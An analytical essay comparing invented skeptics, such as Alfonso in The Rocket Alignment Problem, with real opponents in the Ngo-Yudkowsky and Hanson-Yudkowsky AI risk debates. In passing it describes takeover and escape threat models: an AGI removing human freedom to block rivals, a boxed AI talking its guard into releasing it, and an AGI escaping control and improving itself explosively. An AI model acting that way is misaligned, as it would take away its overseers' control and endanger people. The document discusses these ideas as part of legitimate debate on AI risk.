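# Invented Skeptics and Real Opponents in AI Risk Debates

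## Invented skeptics and recorded opponents

Writers who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy or permanently disempower humanity often make their case as a conversation. In an invented dialogue, one author writes every speaker's lines, including those of the invented skeptic, who doubts the author's view. In a recorded exchange, real, named people argue, and someone publishes the argument as a log, a transcript or a series of posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has produced a good deal of both, so readers can compare the doubts he wrote for his characters with those other people put to him.

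*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), an invented dialogue that MIRI published, is set in a world where nobody yet understands how things move in space. Beth, who works for the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. Alfonso, the skeptic, asks whether she can prove it. She says she cannot and explains why she still worries. He raises another doubt, and she answers that too.

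On 5 September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, put his doubts to Yudkowsky in a chatroom. MIRI later published the chat as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021). Ngo began by agreeing that controlling arbitrarily capable AIs seems very difficult, and asked which kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky replied that people who think the problem is manageable are usually thinking of a particular method and have not noticed that one of its steps is very hard. Ngo answered that he had no such method and was unsure, over a broad range, how hard the problem would be. Yudkowsky had arrived expecting a certain kind of skeptic, and within five minutes Ngo had told him that he held a different position. An invented skeptic like Alfonso could not have corrected Beth in this way.

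### The argument in dispute

Yudkowsky's case, which nearly all the later debates concern in some way, starts from the forecast that developers will likely keep improving AI until they build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, made this the first step in his summary of Yudkowsky's reasoning for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022). Yudkowsky thinks a system that good at solving hard problems would work by searching among possible actions for those whose predicted outcomes suit its goal. He calls this consequentialism, which here means a claim about how capable minds work, not the doctrine in ethics.

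Most goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere. In *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), a public question session that MIRI held after the 2021 conversations, one questioner imagined an AGI that loves steel and enslaves a large part of humanity. The respondent said that a small group of people left free would be unlikely to last. They could build a rival AGI, so the first AGI would have a practical reason to take away their freedom, even without malice. The respondent compared humans under such a system to chimpanzees under humans today, and added that the outcome could be very bad even if the AGI did not kill everyone.

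None of this would be alarming if the system pursued what its makers intended. Getting it to do so is called alignment, and the dispute centres on how hard that is. The pessimists point to how developers train modern systems, adjusting them until their outputs score well. This shapes what a system does in training but leaves open what it will pursue elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors, very strongly and for a very long time, for passing on their genes, yet it did not produce people whose aim in life is to pass on as many genes as possible. As he put it to Ngo, optimizing hard for one thing yields traits that went along with that thing in the original setting. Engineers ordinarily discover such gaps by watching early versions fail, but Yudkowsky replies that a sufficiently powerful AI allows no second try.

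How much warning people would get depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, AI improves smoothly, and developers can learn from systems that are impressive but not yet dangerous. A fast takeoff is abrupt. One proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which each improved AI makes the next improvement. In its index to the conversations, MIRI uses "soft" and "hard" for much the same contrast, and attributes the soft view to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit. Christiano expected developers to scale up existing technology over decades, with effects that grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that its operators could scale up until it destroyed the world. Once developers can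 scale AGI to that level, he thinks, there will be at best another three months to two years in which only a very few groups have it. He thinks humanity will survive only if one of them uses that time to carry out a pivotal act, his term for a single use of advanced AI that stops anyone else from building catastrophic AI.

A skeptic can reject the argument at any of these steps. Alfonso's skepticism about rocketry, applied to AI, amounts to doubting that alignment is a deep problem at all. Ngo doubted that an AI has to be dangerously goal-directed to be very good at science, and Christiano doubted that takeoff would be fast.

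### How MIRI made the 2021 conversations

The chat with Ngo was the first in a series. MIRI set up several Discord channels and brought in people from other groups that work on AI risk. The participants in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* included Yudkowsky, Ngo (by then at OpenAI), Christiano, Shah, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (a foundation that funds AI safety research), and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Holden Karnofsky, Beth Barnes and Jaan Tallinn also contributed.

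Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the sessions between Yudkowsky and Ngo. He called the breaks, asked one man to paraphrase the other when he suspected a misunderstanding, and pointed out possible cruxes, meaning points where a change of mind would change a person's conclusion. Spectators read along live, and both debaters invited them to comment during the break. After each session Ngo wrote a summary in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected phrases in it. Where Ngo had him predicting that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that he was describing the present course, and that an unconditional "will" amounted to giving up. Ngo changed the wording. The summaries in the published log are in that sense joint work, although Ngo marked his summary of the second session as not yet checked by Yudkowsky.

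Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the logs, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting, according to the series page *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The first came out on 15 November 2021. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced that the final posts had appeared on 28 February, and the question session followed on 2 March. In the closing discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a reader put the total length at 198,846 words, based on the forum LessWrong's count.

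MIRI described the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw", which seems fair for the chat itself. According to the note at the top of the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, the editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, figures and links, and removed the names of people who preferred not to appear. They also reordered some messages, because two people typing at once tend to answer each other out of sequence, and marked the changes with extra timestamps. They kept a message that Ngo retracted and labeled it.

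Besides chat, the published logs include summaries and inline comments between the sessions, and *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes emails. The log of the first Ngo sessions opens with a comment that Yudkowsky wrote two months later, on 6 November. In this comment, which comes before Ngo's first question, he explains why some of his early answers look evasive and asks readers not to summarize any one point as his main argument.

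### What the selection could bias

The choice of opponents probably shaped the record more than the editing did. Everyone on the list already took catastrophe from AGI seriously enough to work on it or fund work on it. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Yudkowsky noticed the effect himself, and told Ngo that he would have spent his time explaining different things if Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who dismisses most of these fears, had been running that movement. So an objection may be missing from the logs because none of the participants held it.

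A view may also be missing from the record because somebody held it but preferred not to say it in public. Ngo said that he had stayed off geopolitics partly because he was no expert and partly because it "seems more sensitive for me to make claims about in public". The omission mattered because he also thought that geopolitical disagreement lay behind some of the dispute about pivotal acts. Soares offered to strike sensitive passages. Yudkowsky was reluctant, because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them, and suggested that they talk around such topics instead. He also declined to speculate in print about which technical advances would lead to AGI, although his forecast that AGI would not look like the language models of 2021 rested partly on such ideas. In a follow-up chat, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander began by saying that he assumed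 both of them could edit the log before release.

The hosts also had a side. Soares largely shares Yudkowsky's view, and his long written follow-up to the second session restates Yudkowsky's argument in detail and offers a guess at Ngo's position for Ngo to correct. But Soares also wrote in the published text that some of Ngo's pushback had not received a direct answer, which a mere partisan would have omitted.

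Because Ngo was mostly asking the questions, the exchange was also uneven in that Yudkowsky's claims got most of the scrutiny. Ngo tried to correct this later in September by writing *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a statement of his own beliefs, because until then he had mostly been "poking Eliezer about his views". Fatigue also affected the exchange. The first session ended at half past eleven at night for Ngo, and three and a half hours into the second, he was getting tired and apologized for an unclear question.

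### What each form allows

An author who invents both speakers can put the questions in the order that makes the subject easiest to learn. Alfonso asks about cannons just when Beth needs to explain why they are a useful simplification. Ngo and Yudkowsky, by contrast, spent several minutes on where in a cat's brain planning happens before Ngo said he did not know enough to pursue it. Beth's explanations also fit Alfonso's questions, whereas Yudkowsky acknowledged in his November comment that what he had come to say did not quite match the questions Ngo had brought. A newcomer can read the rocket dialogue in one sitting and learn what question MIRI was asking, but few newcomers will read the 198,846 words of the recorded conversations.

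An invented skeptic, however, knows only what the author knows. Authors can borrow objections from real critics, and good ones do, but each borrowed objection is raised only once, and the author decides how the skeptic responds to the answer. Alfonso can be stubborn, but he cannot find a flaw in Beth's reply that Yudkowsky had not seen. A live opponent may find such a flaw in the second or third round, after hearing the prepared answer.

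Arguing with real opponents also has a drawback, which Yudkowsky raised in the same chat. In 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, and AI abilities later grew a great deal without it. He wondered whether he had missed this by arguing with Hanson "instead of imagining how I could be wrong in either direction". An opponent focuses an author's attention on the opponent's doubts, but the author's actual mistake may lie elsewhere.

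Recorded debates can include invented skeptics too. In the middle of the second session with Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote "My imaginary listener now replies", supplied the listener's objection, and answered it. Soares similarly typed out the protest he expected from future readers. Ngo was able to say whether he shared it, and he told Soares that it was a nice way of phrasing one point he had been trying to make. One commenter in the closing discussion thought that Yudkowsky often matches what people say to a familiar pattern and answers the thinking he associates with that pattern, which is only sometimes the thinking of the person in front of him. The opening minutes with Ngo fit that commenter's impression.

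### Hidden weaknesses

If real opponents add something, it should be possible to point to objections that the author's characters never made and that caused trouble when a person did. Such an objection is a hidden weakness when it meets three conditions:

1. No invented skeptic pressed it.
2. A real opponent put it to the author.
3. The author conceded it, narrowed the claim to meet it, or left it unanswered.

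Suppose a town engineer writes a dialogue arguing for a second bridge because cars queue at the old one every morning. Her invented skeptic complains about the cost and asks whether the queue is as long in summer, and she answers both points. When she defends the plan at a public meeting, a bus driver asks whether the cars are waiting for the bridge or for the traffic light just beyond it. If she admits that she never checked, or says she now wants the bridge only if retiming the light fails, the driver has found a hidden weakness. If she has a count showing that the queue was just as long in a week when the light was out of order, he has raised a new objection and she has answered it. If her invented skeptic had already raised the point about the light, the weakness was never hidden, whatever she says at the meeting.

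The invented dialogue and the recorded exchange have to concern the same claim. Nobody can fault Alfonso for not questioning a fast takeoff, because Beth does not argue for one. An objection counts as unanswered only if no answer appears later in the log, since Yudkowsky says that he often answered Ngo's questions further down than where Ngo asked them. The hardest thing to judge is whether a speaker has narrowed a claim. Ngo paraphrased Yudkowsky as holding that an AI able to do very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general way. Yudkowsky replied that very little is necessary in principle and that he was describing what the first AGI is liable to be like. Whether that is a retreat or the correction of a misreading depends on what he had claimed before Ngo's paraphrase.

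An argument can persuade people despite a hidden weakness, or fail to persuade them despite having none. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had had little luck conveying his central idea to anyone. He compared his listeners to inventors of perpetual motion machines who, when talked out of one design, come back with a more complicated one. On that account, his argument is sound and people fail to grasp it. Ngo suggested instead that Yudkowsky leaned too heavily on one very abstract idea, as he had in the debate with Hanson. Either account would explain why Ngo remained unconvinced.

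## An invented skeptic: The Rocket Alignment Problem (2018)

Beth and Alfonso's world has airplanes and gossip about "spaceplanes", but nobody has invented calculus, and Alfonso believes that the Sun circles the Earth. Unlike Alfonso, readers therefore know that Beth is right to worry, and that the mathematics she needs at first seems unrelated to rockets. Rockets stand for advanced AI, and a soft landing on the Moon stands for alignment. Beth speaks for MIRI, and her institute has the same initials.

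### Alfonso's questions and Beth's answers

In the text that MIRI published, Alfonso opens with rumors that spaceplanes will attack cities, or that evil spirits from the heavens will possess the planes and turn them on their own engineers. He is skeptical, and doubts that airplanes will even climb as high as weather balloons in the next century. Beth answers that the newspapers are fixated on the spirits, which stand for the malicious AI of news stories, and that she is worried about aim. She doesn't respond to the remark about weather balloons, which stands for the doubt that AGI is coming any time soon, and Alfonso never repeats it.

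Alfonso then guesses at what Beth means by aim. He first suggests that she wants fins to keep a spaceplane steady in high wind, and that she should therefore be working with airplane engineers. Beth is glad that others do this work, which corresponds roughly to making present-day AI systems more reliable, but her institute does something else. He next asks whether she fears ill-intentioned people. She replies that it makes no practical difference whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches the rocket, because none of them can aim it. When he suggests invisible barriers or fierce winds on the way, she says she thinks the upper reaches are probably calm.

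Next Alfonso asks what the institute's research has to do with the Moon. He expected detailed lunar maps, which probably stand for detailed accounts of human values. Beth says that nobody can hit the Moon at all yet, so choosing a crater can wait. He points out that planes already fly in curves, because the Earth is round. She tells him that he is drawing much too direct a line between today's mathematics and tomorrow's rocket designs. She gives this reply three times in nearly the same words.

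Alfonso then attacks the method, saying that the work sounds like philosophy, which he calls a stagnant quagmire. Beth shares some of his frustration and says that this is why her institute sticks to questions with definite answers. He objects that no real rocket will follow a perfectly plotted curve, and that pilots will have to steer. She agrees about the steering but says that simple models are useful because people can catch each other's mistakes in them. One researcher claims that a design does a certain thing in a certain scenario, another shows that it does not, and the first can try to repair it. The owner of a vague and complicated design can always reply to criticism that his rocket won't do that. When Alfonso accuses her of wanting the comfort of proofs, she says that she is trying to get past a roughly 0% chance of success, which is where she thinks rocketry stands. The figure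 startles him, but she qualifies it only by Cromwell's Rule, the principle that no claim about the world should get a probability of exactly zero.

Alfonso finally suggests that engineers aim where the Moon is going to be. Beth says her institute considered this very early on and is pretty sure it fails. She gives no reason, and he does not ask for one. He then proposes adding steering fins and asks whether she can prove that no such design will work. She asks him to sketch the rocket's path. "It goes from the Earth to the Moon," he says, and he declines to sketch even a simplified version. He says pilots will keep the Moon in view and steer back if they drift. Beth says fins may stop working once a rocket is high enough, so a pilot badly off course could not turn around. He asks why. She says they can go into that too, and asks again for a sketch.

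Beth ends by saying that a proposal that merely feels as if it might work has roughly a 0% chance of working, while one that seems solid and thoroughly understood might have an 85% chance under the best conditions. Alfonso finds this a bit paranoid, and nothing suggests that she has persuaded him.

### The cannonball

Beth's central example is the "tiling positions" problem, which asks how to fire an ideal cannon on a perfectly spherical, airless Earth so that the ball circles the planet forever. Alfonso likens this to Jules Verne and calls it "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel", a play on "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach in which programmers wrote out reasoning as logical rules. He is voicing the complaint that MIRI's papers, full of logic and proofs, described a kind of AI that nobody was going to build.

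Beth knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. She uses cannons because people have had mathematics for aiming them since the sixteenth century. She cannot even prove that a real rocket, whose thrust keeps changing, won't fly around the Earth in a square. She argues that anyone able to plot a Moon landing would find the cannonball puzzle easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

School physics is now enough to solve it. In a short time *t*, a ball fired horizontally at speed *v* falls by ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, while the surface of a planet of radius *R* curves away beneath it by about (*vt*)²/(2*R*). If the two distances are equal, the ball never gets closer to the ground. That happens when *v*² = *gR*, which for the Earth gives about 7.9 kilometers per second. Knowing this speed would not be enough to get anyone to the Moon, but finding it requires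 understanding that an object in orbit is constantly falling, and a person who didn't understand that could hardly plan the trip.

The puzzle's name alludes to a real MIRI problem, "tiling agents". If an AI designs a more capable successor, which designs another, the first AI needs some way to be confident that its descendants will keep pursuing the same goals, and researchers did not know how to describe such confidence mathematically. The institute's other odd project is adding up more and more vectors of smaller and smaller size, and Alfonso cannot imagine a pilot wishing for smaller vectors. The project is an early attempt at integral calculus, which Beth needs to calculate a rocket's positions from its accelerations. Her name for it, "logical undiscreteness", alludes to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, which is about how to reason about mathematical claims that one has not yet worked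 out.

Yudkowsky is defending basic theory, which MIRI called agent foundations, against the charge that it solves problems no real AI will have. Beth replies that researchers pick these problems because failing at them exposes a confusion. This is a good explanation of why somebody might study cannonballs, but it leaves open whether tiling agents are as central to AI as orbits are to space travel.

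### What Alfonso leaves out

Beth says the aiming problem is the most urgent because it will probably take the longest, and Alfonso doesn't challenge her. A reader on LessWrong, where the dialogue also appeared, rewrote the scene so that he objects. In the rewrite, Alfonso grants that the first few rockets may miss the Moon, and may even fall back and hurt someone. But he says early planes also crashed often while theory and experiment improved each other, and he asks why rockets should be different. Beth has to reply that the first rocket to fly very high and miss will destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun, and Alfonso tells her the analogy is getting strained.

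The parody identifies a real gap. Nothing in rocketry corresponds to Yudkowsky's point about second tries, so Alfonso could not have asked the question without breaking the analogy. A defender of the post replied that an analogy only has to fit in the respects the author uses it for, and that others had argued the point about first tries elsewhere. That is fair, and Yudkowsky does have an answer, so the omission does not hide a weakness in his position. But a newcomer who reads only the dialogue will not find that answer.

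A reviewer who read the post in January 2020 noticed the same gap and thought the framing unintentionally favored MIRI. The reviewer continued the argument as a dialogue between a "MIRI-Skeptic" and a "MIRI-Defender". The Skeptic concedes that nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligent AI, but proposes building AIs slightly smarter than people, behind security that only a far smarter AI could break, and learning from those. The Skeptic argues that a slow takeoff would leave time for this. The Defender replies that there is no theoretical reason to think we could predict the behavior of extremely clever AIs from that of slightly clever ones. The Defender adds that Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI that could only talk to its guard, and was let out twice.

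The first reply is stronger. The second concerns whether people can keep a clever AI contained, and has little bearing on what they could learn from one while it was contained. The reviewer's Skeptic answers "Fair enough but…" and the reviewer ends the exchange there, noting that further replies exist but belong in another dialogue. So the writer also decides when this sharper skeptic stops arguing.

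The same reviewer also objected to the analogy's destination. Once engineers know how to get a rocket into space and how things move there, they have nearly everything they need to reach the Moon, which is in plain view. A theory of how a superintelligent AI makes decisions would still leave open what it wants, and it is unclear what engineers could adjust to change its goals. The reviewer suggested that a better analogy would have travelers who are unsure what is up there and do not know exactly what the Moon is, but admitted that this would have made the post far more convoluted.

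Another commenter, who had worked with present-day AI, openly sided with the spaceplane designers. This commenter argued that once some craft had reached orbit and missed the Moon, engineers could fit a curve relating the Moon's position to the rocket's thrust, and that approximate models are very often good enough. Someone else remarked that a craft already in orbit can reach the Moon by heading for it as it rises over the horizon. A defender replied to the first commenter that basic research does not work that way, and suggested that this might be a crux of their disagreement. Unlike Alfonso, the first commenter had a method and could say what it required. But it requires several launches, so the same approach would work for AI only if people survived the failed attempts.

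Alfonso also cannot ask whether AI today resembles rocketry before calculus in the first place, since he lives inside the comparison.

### Which readers it reached

The post's defenders would say that it never tried to answer this last question. One of them, who knew how the piece had come about, wrote that the dialogue was meant to pinpoint how MIRI saw the state of alignment and its own research, "without trying to argue for those models". A 2015 essay based on an earlier draft of the dialogue had tried to make the same point in plain prose, but this defender thought it had failed to get the point across.

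By that standard the dialogue worked for some people. One reader had known that MIRI was not simply patching failures it expected in future systems, but said they had no idea what it was doing instead until the post showed them that its researchers were trying to become less confused. Another wrote that the case for agent foundations had always been unclear to them before they read it. The dialogue came second of 75 in the vote that closed LessWrong's *2018 Review*, the forum's first annual review of its older posts. But only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and Yudkowsky founded the site.

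During the review, one participant observed that the most useful verdict would come from the post's intended readers, people who had not understood MIRI's problem or were not persuaded that it was one. A few such readers did comment. One, who was just learning about MIRI's research, came away less convinced of its value. This reader expected real AI researchers to be much more competent than the spaceplane engineers and found a direct explanation by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, vastly clearer than the post. The commenter who had sided with the designers did not change their mind. A third, who had not realized that the characters lacked calculus, found Beth's refusal to state the physics very annoying and suspected that it hid an empty argument.

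The January 2020 reviewer was already a fan of MIRI, though skeptical of its approach, and reported no change of opinion either way. The reviewer found that translating rockets into AI took more effort than reading a direct justification would have. They spent about five minutes working out what "tiling" corresponded to before deciding that it was mostly a pun. Another reader got tired after six or seven paragraphs and thought that the format, in which a "humble and correct person argues with smugly incorrect person forever", was a poor way to convince people.

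The comments include no clear case of a skeptic being persuaded, though the dialogue helped some readers understand what MIRI was trying to do. This is weak evidence, since there are only a handful of comments and irritated readers may be more likely to write than indifferent ones.

### A skeptic who cooperates

Alfonso never gives in, and MIRI really faced several of his complaints, but the way he questions Beth helps her. He demands proof, which she can reasonably decline to give, instead of asking how confident she is and on what evidence. He will not describe his own rocket, so she never has to find the flaw in it. Above all, he keeps moving to new topics, and he stays longest on the cannonball, where Beth has the most to say.

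The exchange about fins shows the drawback of an invented skeptic. Beth postpones answering Alfonso's "Why not?", and he doesn't ask again, though an opponent who cared about the answer would have. This doesn't weaken her case about rockets, because every reader can work out that fins push against air and there is no air in space. The corresponding question for AI is whether the methods that correct today's systems will still work on much more capable ones. Yudkowsky has arguments that they won't, but none as settled as the absence of air, and disagreement over that question recurs throughout the debates of 2021.

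Yudkowsky had good reason to write Alfonso this way, because he wanted to explain a kind of research and a skeptic who kept returning to weather balloons would have gotten in the way. He picked questions that he could answer in a way that would teach something. The fact that Beth answers them well is therefore no evidence that she could defend her view against somebody else's questions.

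## Hanson against Yudkowsky (2008)

Ten years before he wrote Alfonso, Yudkowsky debated a real opponent, the economist Robin Hanson. In late 2008 they answered each other in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 stage debate. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an extremely fast takeoff, in which one AI becomes far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours.

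Hanson thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. A blogger at Econlib (2013), who conditionally took Hanson's side, was surprised that he granted this much. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

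### Two models of growth

Hanson began with the history of growth, which he saw as long steady stretches broken by a few jumps to a faster rate. He counted four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. He thought the pattern suggested that another jump was roughly due, and that it would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. He guessed that brain emulations, software copies of particular human brains, would come before hand-coded AI.

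Hanson also expected enormous change, but he expected the gains to be shared. The first life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival form, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then, so competitors could copy the leader.

Yudkowsky's model was about optimization, by which he meant any process that finds rare good designs in a vast space of possible ones. Natural selection does this, and so does human thought. In both cases the products improve while the process that makes them stays nearly the same. Mutation and selection remained simple as they produced very complicated cats over millions of years. Scientists build on earlier science, but with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the optimization process itself.

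He illustrated this with a wheelbarrow. If a laborer pushes it at a constant speed *c*, it covers a distance *ct* in time *t*, which is a straight line on a graph. If its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially, as *e*^(*kt*). He expected a self-improving AI to get almost nowhere below some threshold and to explode above it. Such a threshold can arise if each improvement lets the AI find *r* further improvements of the same size. If *r* is 0.5, the total never passes 2, counting the first improvement, but if *r* is 1.1, it grows without limit.

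Yudkowsky's best argument used Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, thinking at the speed of neurons, produced that trend. He argued that if better-designed minds running a million times faster took over their work, progress should speed up, and said he would be indignant if it didn't. But Hanson already expected a great speedup, and a speedup alone is no reason to think the gains would stay with one project. Hanson pointed out this omission as early as June 2008, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had so far said nothing about how unequal the transition would be.

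Yudkowsky later argued that different AIs would have trouble exchanging what they had learned, because each would form its own concepts and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". An AI that improved itself would therefore keep the benefit to itself.

### What Hanson pressed

Yudkowsky also invented some objectors in his posts. In his June essay he imagined people asking whether each step in intelligence might need exponentially more rewriting. He replied that natural selection, pushing at a roughly constant rate, had produced humans without taking exponentially longer for each step. In a 2013 paper he argued, partly hypothetically, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law to continue even after superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the passage. Yudkowsky noted that minds running a million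 times faster than ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through all the time from Socrates to Alan Turing in under 21 hours. He asked whether they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

The question is a good one to put to Kurzweil because it is hard to answer yes. Hanson's position was less vulnerable to it. Yudkowsky had complained in June that it seemed absurd to predict a one-month doubling time whether the next big innovation was a self-improving AI or a pill that adds five IQ points. Hanson replied that he had never said the rate would be the same either way. His estimate was for the next innovation, without specifying what it would be.

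Hanson also imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve one another, keeps them to itself, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He pointed out that Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse and also showed hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

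Yudkowsky found comparing a computer mouse to a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". When Hanson listed factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead of its competitors, such as leaks, shared standards and the number of competitors, Yudkowsky agreed with all of them. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input, and thought it helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human tool-building teams.

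The objection that gave Yudkowsky the most trouble was about his method. Hanson said that he relied on ideas from the study of economic growth, "vetted over decades by thousands of researchers", while Yudkowsky relied on his own ideas, which he had not tested on a range of other cases. Hanson tested them by reasoning that if changes to the optimizing process matter most, the biggest speedups in history should coincide with such changes. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as two such changes in human history. But Hanson thought it implausible that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He also didn't think that scientific thinking was the key to industry, since it had appeared in many times and places.

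Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations. He then sketched a history in which farming comes first and eventually leads to cities and writing, much as Hanson had said. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to cause a speedup if these changes had no relation to past speedups. The book prints no further comments under that post, but Yudkowsky returned to the theme in later posts.

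Yudkowsky pointed out that I. J. Good and other AI researchers had proposed an intelligence explosion before him, but proposing the idea is not the same as testing it. When Hanson suggested at a conference in Oxford that he check the theory against past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never thought of doing so. He acknowledged that the theory supported only loose, qualitative predictions, such as that things should speed up. He contrasted this with plotting the path of the first Moon rocket, where every piece is predictable and a calculation can be trusted. The characters in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* lack that kind of calculation.

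The historical test probably meets the three conditions for a hidden weakness, at least partly. Yudkowsky's imagined questioners had asked about diminishing returns and chips. Hanson asked where else the theory had worked, and Yudkowsky stopped claiming that his scheme had anticipated farming. But his claim about self-improving AI did not depend on farming, and he never withdrew it.

Hanson's precedents had a weakness as well. Yudkowsky complained that putting brains, farming, industry and AI under the single word "singularity" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a similar point using the example of a 100-megaton bomb, arguing that past economic transitions are a guide to the world after the blast only if we already know that it will still have an economy. Hanson himself gave a one-quarter to one-half chance that his series of growth jumps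 would not continue roughly as before.

### The error on the other side

In the following decade AI improved very quickly, mostly because developers trained fairly simple systems on far more computing power, an approach neither man had made central. In September 2021 Ngo told Yudkowsky that his early writings had relied too much on the abstract idea of recursive self-improvement and had not sufficiently considered how messy such ideas become in practice.

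Yudkowsky accepted that he had made a foreseeable mistake but described it differently, as Ngo and Yudkowsky recorded. He had concentrated on self-improvement, "the most powerful argument I had to overcome Robin's objections", and had missed a more boring way those objections could fail sooner: people could throw 10,000 of Google's AI chips at a problem and actually get progress. He compared himself to someone who worries about whether a company's app can handle a million users when the company will fail earlier because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. He mainly blamed himself for being influenced by an audience that was "nodding along very seriously to Robin's arguments". He thought that if he had been arguing with somebody who kept saying AI would come faster, he might have looked at plain scaling and had a chance to be explicitly wrong about it.

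Ngo thought this was more than an error of focus. He said Yudkowsky's argument implicitly assumed that nothing else would come along and make self-improvement much less relevant, and that the argument was incorrect with that premise included. Yudkowsky said "Sure" and added that he had since learned to state such premises aloud. He still held that a sufficiently smart AGI that escapes control will improve itself explosively. He said he had always meant self-improvement as the way AI would go far beyond human level, and had not claimed that AI would need it to get there.

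Because Hanson was pressing him to show that AI could advance quickly, Yudkowsky had little reason to ask whether he was being too cautious. An author working alone could have spent a page or two on an invented character who thought the author was too cautious. But authors don't have to do this, and such a character is useful only if the author can think of what it should say.

Hanson even supplied part of the missing idea. In a post after the 2011 debate, he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. He meant this as a reason to doubt that a clever new design would let one team race ahead, but it can also be read as a hint that AI could improve very fast once somebody paid for enough hardware.

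### How later writers scored the forecasts

In 2023 a writer using the name 1a3orn searched the book for predictions that events had since tested, and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The test was whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. The verdicts cover side predictions, because in 2023 nobody could yet score the central dispute over whether a self-improving project would leave everyone else behind.

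| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, slightly more likely | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Unlikely | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
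| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Little, with the right design | A great deal | Unclear |
| How many insights are still missing? | About ten, perhaps fewer | Many small ones | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson did a little better, in large part because of the question about computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly from 1996. AlexNet, the image-recognition system usually treated as the start of the deep learning boom, succeeded in 2012 largely because its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them build a much bigger network.

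Readers who replied under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed several of its judgments. One suggested that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a few of today's papers than from a shipment of today's chips. That may be true, but it doesn't make the desktop estimate correct. Another would have judged the question about sharing in Yudkowsky's favor, because developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. Others answered that people can combine two networks by averaging their internal numbers, though this seems to need networks with a common starting point. The fourth row seems to me more important to the dispute, since a rival can catch up by copying a better method without copying what a system knows.

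On the role of human knowledge, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly that way. 1a3orn noted that general systems such as GPT-4 learn from a large fraction of all human writing, which favors Hanson if such systems turn out to be the ones that matter. But Hanson had admired Cyc, whose staff entered knowledge by hand, and one commenter argued that on his view deep learning should not have worked at all.

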